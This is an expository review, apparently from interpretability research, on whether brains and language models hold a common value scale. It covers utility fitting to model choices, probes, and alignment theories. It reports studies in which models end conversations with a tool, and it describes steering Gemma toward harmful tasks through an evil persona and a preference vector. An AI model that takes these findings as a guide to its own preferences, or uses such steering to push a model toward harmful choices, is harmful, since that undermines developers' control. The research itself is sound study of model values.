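The example in Sripada's article is a choice between two job candidates. A has the better personality and B the better work ethic, and employers choose each about half the time. Adding a third candidate, S, who is very similar to A, changes the shares from 50–50 to about 25% for A, 25% for S and 50% for B. In a version of decision field theory for several options, each candidate has a separate running total. Only B gains when the employer's attention is on work ethic, while A and S both gain when it is on personality, and noise determines which of those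 two finishes ahead.

This reply refutes the claim that context effects are incompatible with a shared scale, because the model puts personality and work ethic on one scale and still predicts the effect. But each candidate's total depends on who else has applied, so Hayden and Niv's objection to values that are independent of the alternatives still stands.

The effect doesn't support a common currency either. An employer who can't weigh personality against work ethic might pick one of them at random and hire the best candidate by that standard. This employer would also choose B half the time and split the other half between A and S. To distinguish this strategy from decision field theory, researchers could remove S and make A's personality much better. In decision field theory, A's larger advantage adds more to its total, so employers should choose A more often. An employer who uses one standard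 at a time would still choose A only half the time, because A was already winning on personality.

Sripada's reply that people use value to pick their shortcuts is less successful, although there is some evidence for it. People tend to rely on a few attributes when those are enough to find the best option, and to combine more when they are not. Lieder and Griffiths's results favored a model in which people learn how worthwhile each strategy is over three simpler models. But Sripada concedes that someone who uses a shortcut does not choose among the options directly by value. If people in the symbol experiments decided that remembering wasn't worth the effort, a common currency might explain why they ignored the symbols, but that would not mean they had compared the symbols with the charts on one scale.

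Sripada also makes a version of Montague and Berns's argument that an animal that faces many trade-offs needs a common currency. The argument is a good reason to expect a shared scale where an animal often makes fine trade-offs, but it is weaker for choices that a simple rule can handle. Walasek and Brown suggest that evolution could have given people a taste for both symmetrical faces and high-calorie drinks without giving them any way to trade one against the other.

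### Weak inputs or no shared scale

The symbol experiments leave two main possibilities. Learned values might reach a shared scale in a weakened form, or people might have no scale that covers both symbols and charts. Adding a third kind of reward, such as cash, could help to distinguish them. Suppose a person is indifferent between an 80% symbol and a 65% pie chart, and between that chart and 30p. If the symbol has a weakened value on a shared scale, the person should also be indifferent between the symbol and about 30p. If people compare each pair of reward types separately, the three exchange rates need not be consistent. Inconsistent rates would still be ambiguous, because people might try harder to remember the symbol when the alternative is cash.

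Researchers could also make the symbols easier to remember by replaying some of each symbol's results, one at a time, just before each choice. People would still have to work out the symbol's value from experience, whereas displaying its record of wins would turn it into a described option. If the slope then rose to 1, the scale was probably already there and the problem was retrieval.

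## What the brain evidence predicts for neural networks

Montague and Berns argued that animals need a common currency because they have to choose between acts with no natural common measure. Language models face such choices too, such as whether to finish a job quickly or spend longer checking it. But animals face several other pressures that might favour a shared scale, and only some of these apply to networks.

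### Four pressures on an animal

An animal has one body, so it can't walk to the pond and back to its kill at the same time. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) points out that the animal must therefore resolve any conflict between its needs before it acts. A language model faces a similar constraint because it writes one token at a time. Its last step gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities, which combines everything that influences the next token. But this doesn't require the model to compute a value for each option, because the last step can also combine the results of separate comparisons, as in Mechanism B.

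An animal's needs also compete, and their urgency keeps changing. Water is worth more to a thirsty animal, so its brain has to keep adjusting how much food the animal would give up for a drink. A language model has no stores of water or salt to run down. The closest equivalent is its context, since an instruction to hurry can make speed matter more than accuracy. A network may therefore need to adjust how much each consideration counts, but not necessarily to put them all on one scale. Dulberg and colleagues note that combining objectives into a single number may even be undesirable when their relative importance varies.

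A system can also keep separate values for separate contexts. *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Moneta, Grossman and Schuck, 2024) describes an experiment in which people chose between coloured, moving stimuli, and a cue showed whether colour or movement would earn points. The vmPFC represented the best value on the irrelevant feature as well as on the relevant one, and a signal for the current context affected which value dominated. A network that plays many personas might work similarly.

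The analogy is weakest for the learning signal. An animal's brain has to turn a meal or an injury into something it can learn from, because nothing outside the brain scores these events. When developers train a network, a separate program does the scoring and the training algorithm works out how to change each connection, so the network never has to receive or represent the score. Animals also keep learning all their lives, whereas developers usually fix a model's connections before releasing it.

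Long connections in a brain take up space and use energy. If ten systems that evaluate options each had to connect to ten systems that control movement, the brain would need 100 connections. A hub carrying one value signal would reduce that to 20. This reason for having a hub largely disappears in a transformer, where every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

A related argument about learning does apply to neural networks. A system that learned a separate exchange rate for every pair among 100 kinds of option would need 4,950 rates, but a system with a single scale would need only 100 values. A single scale would also let a network choose sensibly between options it had never compared in training. This is probably the best reason to expect one in a large network, though the network could still represent the values in many places, and other influences on its choices could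 bypass them.

### What different kinds of training require

Some networks output values by design. In a *deep Q-network*, each output node gives the value of one possible action, which is the total future reward predicted to follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest value. It therefore has a common currency for its actions, and everything that affects its choice passes through those outputs. Value can be much less prominent in the layers before them. Moneta and colleagues argue that a network can maximise value without value dominating its internal activity.

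The critic in an actor-critic system estimates the value of situations rather than actions, so its output is closer to progress value than to option value. Developers who train language models with proximal policy optimisation, a common actor-critic method, usually train a critic too, but they don't need it after training.

Developers often also train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each answer a single number. They fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, typically with a formula in which only the difference between the two scores matters. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A reward model scores poems and computer code on one scale by design, but the language model trained on those scores is a different network and doesn't need to contain a copy of that scale.

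Language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text, most of it written by people, and they output only probabilities. Good predictions depend on knowing what people want, since a story about a thirsty hiker is likely to continue with a search for water. We should therefore expect these models to represent value, but it may be value to the hiker or to any other character a model can write about.

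*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They then train the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the original model as a baseline. An observer can work out the reward that the trained model's probabilities imply:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

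Here π is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the original model's probability, and β is a constant that developers set. The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B, and β is 0.1, A's implied reward is about 0.14 higher than B's. The observer needs both models to calculate this reward, so it is an as-if utility that the trained model need not contain.

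*Group-relative methods* have the model write several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's score with the group's average. The usual version then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the learning signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 produce the same signals. These methods don't need a critic, and in this example the training signal doesn't preserve how much better the good answers were, which a common currency is supposed to represent.

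A language model could still develop an internal score because a score is useful. But none of these methods requires one, so researchers have to look for it rather than assume it exists.

### One learner or one for each need

Dulberg and colleagues tested whether a single learner is the best way to handle competing needs. They simulated an agent on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent's internal level of each resource started at 0.5 and fell slightly at every step. The agent had to bring all four levels to 5 and keep them there. It could see only its own levels and the resources in the nine squares around it.

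One version of the agent used a single deep Q-network and one reward for all four needs. The other, modular version used four smaller networks, each trained only on the reward for its own need. It added up the four networks' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters, and the researchers had tuned the settings to suit the single-network version.

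The single learner did better when it spent longer moving mostly at random at the start. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners with almost no random movement, because pursuing one need took it to places where it learned about the others. *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations* makes the same point about agents with several objectives.

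Halfway through, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover. A later paper by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments and finds that modular agents also cope well as the number of needs grows. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains why a single learner can struggle with many needs. Ten variables with ten levels each have ten billion combinations, but ten learners that each follow one variable handle only ten levels apiece.

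Part of the modular agent's robustness in the 2022 experiment may come from the reward formula. The single learner's reward was the fall in its total drive, *D*, which depends on how far each level is from its target:

$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

Suppose food is 4 below its target and everything else is at its target. A meal that reduces the gap to 3 lowers *D* from 16 to 9, for a reward of 7. If another level is stuck 15 above its target, the same meal lowers *D* from about 225.57 to 225.18, for a reward of only 0.39. The modular agent's food network would still receive 7. A single learner whose reward came from the plain sum of squared distances would also receive 7, so it might have performed much better.

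The modular agent also has a common currency. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the agent's modules as competing when it selects an action, but in the 2022 simulations they competed by having their values added together. Adding them only makes sense if a unit of value means the same for food as for water. The experiment therefore shows an advantage in combining needs late, just before the agent acts, but not in keeping them separate throughout. It also doesn't show that training would divide a network into modules, since the researchers built the modules and gave each its own reward. A language model that learns from one combined score gets no such separate signals.

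### A goal that developers could replace

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have held two very different expectations about goals inside networks. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a plan that would work if a network had something like a slot for its goal. The plan assumes that the network develops an internal concept of something worth aiming for, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Developers would find both and connect the search to the concept.

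Wentworth expects such a process partly because people seem to have one. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he lists a colleague's tasks at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A search process that can take new goals also helps break a problem into smaller ones. Someone who wants to ship books has to find a courier, which is a new goal with its own search. Developers would replace only the outermost goal, and the network would work out the smaller ones.

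The best objection is that training favours shortcuts that work for only one goal. One commenter cites Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised ways of judging which moves are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those judgements would be of little use. Another commenter imagines a system that generates ten plans and picks the best. Most of its goal-directed work would go into generating the ten, and a new goal would only change which one it picked.

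Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point is a useful guide wherever that point is. This is a good answer for mazes, but training a network on a narrow range of goals would do little to favor such general shortcuts over faster ones.

Finding the parts could also be difficult. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers don't really know what counts as search, and *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy. Wentworth concedes that the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, but *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) still includes it as the final step of his approach to alignment.

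A goal slot would be a bottleneck for the goals that reached the search, but unlike a common currency, it would not need to put them on one scale. For example, it could contain "ship the books by Christmas" without anything in the network determining how much money that was worth.

### Many values that depend on context

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope expect something closer to a collection of habits. In their *shard theory*, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, which creates many separate influences on decisions, called *shards*, that become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose brain produces a reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The person gradually acquires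 a friendship shard, which affects their choices when friends are relevant.

*Shard Theory* applies the same idea to large neural networks and suggests that some shards could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. A language model might have one shard that favours polite answers when a user is upset and another that favours passing tests when the model is writing code.

Turner and Pope's main reason is that reward strengthens the computations that produced a success, and doesn't give the model the goal of pursuing reward. That fits what we know about policy gradient training, but it doesn't show how unified the result will be. If one simple computation produced success in thousands of different contexts, training would keep strengthening it.

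Shard theory also has difficulty when several shards are active at once. If politeness pushes towards one answer with a strength of 2 and passing a test pushes towards another with a strength of 3, the two strengths have to be compared on a common scale, as the votes were in Mechanism B. Shard theory is therefore a stronger argument against stable scores for whole options than against any shared scale. It is also hard to test until someone specifies what counts as a single shard, because a researcher could explain almost any surprising choice by adding another shard.

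### A signal that keeps or discards thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI systems safer, argues in *Valence series 1. Introduction* (2023) that the brain does have a central signal, which he calls *valence*. If the thought "I could open the window right now" has positive valence, it persists and you may get up and open the window. If its valence is negative, your brain drops the thought and comes up with another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise turns in a random direction. In his account, pain, hunger and expectations about the future all influence behaviour through valence, so it would be both a single scale and a bottleneck.

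In Byrnes's account, valence belongs to thoughts, so a researcher could not look up a single value that someone assigns to going to the gym. The thought of keeping a New Year's resolution may have positive valence for them, while the thought of a cold, smelly gym has negative valence.

Byrnes also distinguishes real valence from imagined valence. You can imagine being furious when you are at most mildly annoyed, and you can imagine finding a thought appealing when it doesn't appeal to you now. Only real valence determines whether the thought persists. A similar distinction could matter in language models, which learn from text full of other people's likes and dislikes. A probe might accurately measure how much a character would enjoy a task without helping to predict what the model will choose.

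In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues that valence represents how good something is, rather than being a command such as "more of this!" A bare command could control behaviour without representing value, in which case it would not be mechanistic value.

The main weakness of Byrnes's argument is that it is nearly true by definition. He says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If so, no choice could count against the claim, and the evidence has to come from finding the signal in the brain. Tye (2018), in *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing*, describes several strategies, at different levels, that the brain uses to tell good from bad. These strategies could all feed one final signal, but they could also influence behaviour separately.

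Byrnes's argument also relies on the brain being a kind of actor-critic system. A network built the same way would have a similar signal by design. A language model has no built-in component that accepts or rejects its thoughts, so any equivalent would have to arise during training.

### Four tests for a central representation

Wentworth, Turner and Pope, and Byrnes could all accept that a network contains signals that rise with value. Researchers who find such a signal can use four tests to determine whether it is a central representation:

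1. *It covers unlike options.* Researchers can fit a probe to choices between writing tasks and then try it on choices between a writing task and, say, a sum of money. It isn't enough for the probe to rank the tasks correctly and the sums correctly. If the model is indifferent between a poem and £5, both should have the same reading.
2. *It moves when preferences move.* If a new persona makes the model prefer the physics problem to the poem, the readings should change places, even though the descriptions of the tasks haven't changed. A signal for difficulty or topic would stay where it was.
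3. *Changing it changes choice.* The change should also be the right size. If the poem has a reading of 5 and the problem has a reading of 7, raising the poem's by 2 should make the model indifferent, and so should lowering the problem's by 2. Steering that merely confused the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.
4. *Nothing affects choice by going around it.* Researchers can replace an option while they hold its signal at the old reading. Suppose that replacing a harmless task with a harmful one normally cuts the model's rate of choosing it from 80% to 20%. If the rate still falls to 65% when the signal can't change, a quarter of the effect is going around it.

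The fourth test is the hardest to pass because researchers can try only some options and have to hold the signal fixed everywhere the network stores it. Even a small effect that bypasses the signal can matter a great deal if it determines whether the model accepts a harmful task.

In the brain, the OFC and vmPFC do fairly well on the first two tests, at least for familiar rewards. Stimulation provides some evidence for the third, but neither area passes the fourth for every kind of choice. If large networks resemble brains in this respect, researchers should expect to find signals that track value across many kinds of option and can shift choices, but that the network can often function without.

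## Utilities fitted to model choices, and probes that read them

Researchers looking for a value scale in a language model usually start with its choices. They use the choices to estimate a utility for each option, then check whether a linear probe can read those utilities from the model's activations. The utilities usually come from a *Thurstonian* model, a statistical method psychologists developed for human judgements. It allows for inconsistent answers, since a language model, like a person, may answer the same question differently when asked again.

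### From percentages to utilities

In a Thurstonian model, an option has no fixed utility. Each time it comes up, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher draw. The curve for option A has a mean, μ_A, which is how good A is on average, and a variance, σ²_A, which measures how much A's utility changes from one occasion to the next. If the draws for A and B are independent, the probability of choosing A over B is:

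$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose writing a poem has a mean utility of 1, proofreading a letter 0 and filling in a tax form −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. Any two variances add up to 1, so each probability depends only on the difference in means. The model picks the poem over the letter Φ(1) = 84% of the time and the letter over the form Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time. If the poem's variance were 3.5, the denominator would be √(3.5 + 0.5) = 2, and the model would pick the poem over the letter only 69% of the time.

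A computer starts with a guess at the means and variances and adjusts them until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. In the original example, the fitted utilities also predict that the model will pick the poem over the form Φ(1.5) = 93% of the time. Researchers can check this prediction against choices they left out of the fit. If the model usually picked the form over the poem, no set of means and variances could match all three results.

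A simpler version gives every option the same variance, so the probability is Φ(μ_A − μ_B). *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of Gilg and colleagues' work, uses this version. With about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

The gap between two fitted utilities depends on how consistently the model chooses one option over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures the gap with gambles. Consistency can be misleading, because a model might always take £11 over £10 but be torn between either sum and a mug. The fit would have to put both sums close to the mug, and would then wrongly predict that the model is nearly indifferent between £10 and £11.

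### Larger models choose more coherently

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models. The options were 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed each model two options at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter.

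A set of 500 options has 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues first asked the model about a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then asked mainly about pairs with similar utilities whose options had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted the utilities again. Their default rule uses about 9,000 pairs for 500 options.

Larger models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, compared with a quarter if the choices were random. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preference in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

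A correct ranking is enough for a perfect score on this measure, so the researchers also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, a lottery's utility was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This was also true for events such as elections, where the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. These results are better evidence of a common currency than the accuracy figures are.

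The utilities also predicted some open-ended answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for the utilities inside the models. They showed a model one outcome at a time and fitted linear probes to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility from the model's activations. They used the Thurstonian formula to turn the predictions for two outcomes into a prediction of which one the model would choose. The probes were close to chance in the smallest models, but in the largest they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. They were also more accurate in later layers.

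We would expect probe accuracy to improve with depth if a model first works out what an outcome involves and then how good it is. Accuracy could also improve because later layers represent descriptive facts more clearly, such as whether anyone dies, and a probe could predict many choices from those facts.

### Comparing past conversations

Most of Mazeika's outcomes were hypothetical. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues instead had models compare conversations. According to Williams, they gave a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The conversations fell into more than 300 categories, from clerical work to abuse from users. The researchers also had models compare images and audio clips, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. They tested 56 models in all.

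The Center for AI Safety reports average scores for different kinds of conversation, on a scale where zero separates good experiences from bad. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to make the model break its rules −1.63.

The researchers also showed models one conversation at a time and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how happy the conversation had made them. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the fitted utilities, and the two measures agreed more in larger models. On average, then, one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other, which is not much for two questions about the same thing. The measures may agree more in larger models because those models have a more coherent internal value, or just because they have a clearer idea of how a pleasant assistant would answer both questions.

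The researchers also gave models a tool for ending the conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with lower utilities, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. As an alternative explanation, Williams suggests that a model may have learned which requests are inappropriate, and that this could lead it both to end such conversations and to report being sad about them.

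In another experiment, researchers optimised inputs, called *euphorics*, until models preferred them in forced choices. Euphorics also raised models' happiness ratings and made their responses more positive, which suggests that these measures have a common cause. But that cause could be cheerful content. One text euphoric describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and children's laughter. The image euphorics look like noise to people, but models report seeing kittens and baby pandas in them.

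Ren's team also trained probes on 12 open-weight models, using activations from the last token of a conversation. The models had not yet read the question about happiness at that token, so the question could not have created the information the probes used. According to Williams, the probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted directly to choices.

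### How much depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

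Mazeika and colleagues had checked for similar effects by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording them, relabelling the options and putting the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. Both results can be right, because each utility combines many answers, with the options presented in both orders. Some effects that distort a single survey answer therefore cancel out. But none of these variations let the model decline to choose.

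Khan and colleagues report that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Forced choices could therefore make a model appear to have strong preferences, especially where researchers convert utilities into exchange rates. The paper's best-known result is one such exchange rate, in which GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

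Suppose a model usually says it is indifferent between saving a life in Japan and one in the United States, but picks Japan 80% of the time if it has to choose. If the two variances add up to 1, the gap in utility is about 0.84. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

If *a* is 0.4 for both countries, about eight American lives make up a gap of 0.84, because 0.4 × ln 8 ≈ 0.83. The model would then seem to value a Japanese life eight times as much as an American one, even though it would have chosen "indifferent" if that had been an option.

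Mazeika and colleagues argue that models can express indifference in a forced choice by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it consistently took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it consistently took the car. Averaging over both orders counts the constant "A" as a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

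This is good evidence that some apparent inconsistency is indifference. But the averaging only works if the model settles choices it doesn't care about by sticking to one letter. It would not correct for a slight lean towards Japan. The car example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o considers the options equal or can't compare them. Researchers could find out by raising the sum in small steps, as with the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo.

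### Whether the utilities predict anything else

If a fitted utility measures something the model is trying to bring about, offering an outcome with higher utility might make the model work harder. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this. The researchers fitted utilities for 28 combinations of model and outcome type, and every fit predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then gave models tasks framed as competitions and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each comparison used the same task with two outcomes, one from the top third of the model's ranking and one from the bottom third. As the title indicates, the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives.

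This is evidence against treating the utilities as general goals, but weaker evidence against an internal value scale. Developers train models to do their best on every task, so a model may be unable to try harder for an outcome it prefers.

Utilities can also change with the context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products in about 140,000 trials. They wanted to know whether the models fitted a theory of human choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which people score a product by weighing its quality against its price:

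$$u = \alpha_Q \times \text{quality} - \alpha_P \times \text{price}$$

In the theory, the context determines the weights. Suppose a fancy jam costs £3 more than a standard one and scores 20 points higher for quality. In a convenience store, a shopper might give each pound a weight of 1 and each point of quality a weight of 0.1. The fancy jam then scores 2 − 3 = −1 relative to the standard one, so the shopper buys the standard jam. In an organic farm shop, the shopper might think of jam as a treat and double the weight on quality. The fancy jam then scores 4 − 3 = +1, so the shopper buys it instead.

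The models' choices shifted in the direction the theory predicts. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical purchase. Even paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account made them choose it 36% more often. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive to context.

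However, the weights shifted as predicted in only 26% of the combinations of model and context, with a suggestion of luxury making the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 62% only one of these changes occurred, and in 12% both went in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues conclude that models choose by different mechanisms from people. This conclusion assumes that the theory is right about people, whom they did not test on the same questions.

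Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality in both kinds of context, so the choices were not random. Sun and colleagues describe them as consistent with utility maximisation, but a model can maximise a different utility function in each context. Utilities fitted to a model's choices in one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

### One number by construction

A linear probe always returns one number, whether or not the network computes one. It is also trained to predict single numbers, because a Thurstonian model gives each option one mean utility. The probe can therefore add up an option's features even if the network doesn't, as it did for the network that compared two tasks by interest and ease without computing an overall score for either task.

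Gemma-3-27B strongly prefers maths and fiction to harmful requests. If maths tasks have an average utility of 1 and harmful ones an average of −2, a probe that detects only those two categories can predict many choices, even if Gemma never computes a score for either. Ren's probes could likewise predict many of the models' preferences just by recognising the kind of conversation. For example, positive personal reflection scores almost four units higher than an attempt to make the model break its rules.

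Gilg and colleagues used several controls for this problem. They fitted their probe to utilities from one set of choices and tested it on different tasks with utilities from a separate set. They also trained probes on all but one of their 14 topics and tested them on the one left out. Leaving out the topic lowered the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities for Gemma only from about 0.87 to 0.83, and for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, from about 0.94 to 0.87. The predictions therefore didn't depend only on how much each model liked each topic, but they could still have depended on descriptive features that occur in every topic, such as difficulty.

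A *text-encoder baseline* tests for such features more generally. A text encoder is a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. Gilg and colleagues used the same utilities to fit a probe to the output of one encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The encoder plays no part in Gemma's choices, so its probe can predict the utilities only from the content of the tasks. The probes on both language models were more accurate than this baseline, which suggests that they use information beyond content. But the encoder is a smaller network and may simply represent the content less well.

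Changing a model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same is more informative. With the default persona, both Gemma's probe and the encoder's scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, its probe scored the harmful tasks higher, but the encoder's did not, even though the encoder received the same conversation. The encoder's probe did reverse its scores for true and false statements after an instruction to lie, so the encoder was capable of such a reversal. Gemma's reversal is hard to explain if its probe reads only a fixed description of the task.

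None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Williams makes this criticism of Ren's study, whose choice data establish at most an as-if utility. The probes add some evidence that the models represent how much they prefer each conversation, but the researchers never intervened on the directions they found. Williams suggests steering a model along such a direction, while keeping the conversation the same, to see whether the model ends it. If it did, a signal inside the model would have changed its behaviour. Gilg and colleagues did intervene on Gemma, and Williams considers their preference vector the strongest evidence so far of something like a mechanistic common currency in a language model.

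## Steering a model's choices with a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues call the direction they found in Gemma-3-27B a *preference vector*. Steering along it gave them almost complete control over which of two tasks Gemma chose. The same method had almost no effect on the larger model they tried. It is also unclear how much an ordinary choice depends on the vector.

### Finding the vector

The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition maths problems, harmful requests, and requests that bring a model's values into conflict. Gemma had to name the task it chose and then do it, so it was choosing its own next task rather than judging hypothetical events. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to these choices, then fitted a linear probe on 5,000 of the tasks and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

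For the probe, the researchers gave Gemma each task separately. They recorded its state at the *end-of-turn token*, which marks the end of the user's message, because the state at that point can include information from the whole task. Since Gemma was given only one task, the recorded state could not reflect a comparison between two options. This is an advantage over many recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, where Hayden and Niv suspect that apparent values are really preferences between the available options.

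The probes' predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, and the correlations fell only slightly on unseen topics. For the unseen-topic correlations, the researchers pooled the predictions across all those topics, so a probe that ranked the maths problems correctly and the stories correctly, but misjudged how the two compare, would have scored worse. The small drop is some evidence for a shared scale, at least among tasks.

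A probe can predict utilities fairly well without any valuation in the model, though. At layer 2 of Gemma's 62 layers, where the model has done little more than register the words, a probe reached a correlation of about 0.6. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the earlier write-up of the project, describes a probe on the version of Gemma that had learned only to predict text. This probe predicted the finished assistant's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, although it lost much more accuracy on new topics. That version of Gemma may represent what an assistant would like, or it may just represent features of tasks that later training makes attractive.

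### Readings that follow the model's preferences

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe readings move with Gemma's preferences by changing those preferences with prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". For each task, they measured the change in how often Gemma chose it and the change in its probe reading. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 among tasks about the subject of the prompt. The earlier write-up gives a correlation of 0.65 across all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt.

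A probe could pass this test by detecting that cheese is praised in the prompt and mentioned in the task. The researchers therefore gave Gemma conflicting tastes. For example, they told it that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, then offered it a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify how much each taste should count, but the changes in the probe's readings still correlated with the changes in Gemma's choices at 0.88.

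In a subtler test, Gemma played a character with a ten-sentence biography. The researchers changed only one sentence, which made the character either fascinated or bored by some subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen.

The readings also reversed by a large amount with the evil persona. Across 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, the harmful requests scored an average of 4.52 lower than the harmless ones with the default persona and 1.15 higher with the evil one. For the text encoder, the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01 without reversing, so the content of the conversation may explain part of the shift in Gemma but probably not the reversal.

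However, the reversal appeared only when the researchers supplied a reply that carried out the request and took the reading at the end of that reply. At the end of the request, before any reply, the gap narrowed but harmful requests still scored lower. In Qwen, the gap narrowed at both points but did not reverse at either. But Gemma's evil persona already prefers harmful tasks when it has to choose, before it has written anything, so the vector seems to carry only part of what determines the persona's choices at that stage.

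### Control over the choice

To steer Gemma's choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the model's state at every token of one task's description and subtracted it at every token of the other's. They did this at layer 23 and set the strength as a percentage of the state vector's average length. At a strength of 6%, Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when steered against it and about 99% of the time when steered towards it. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

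The researchers chose 6% after seeing the results, and about a quarter of the 150 test pairs shared a task with the pairs they used to pick the layer. Neither fact is likely to explain a swing from 1% to 99%.

The earlier write-up reported a much weaker effect. Steering shifted the probability of a choice by only about 17%, even though the researchers had picked pairs on which Gemma was already undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier vector came from layer 31, close to where the probe performs best, but a later sweep showed that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. By layer 31, Gemma may already have used the tasks' values, so changing them there would have less effect on the choice.

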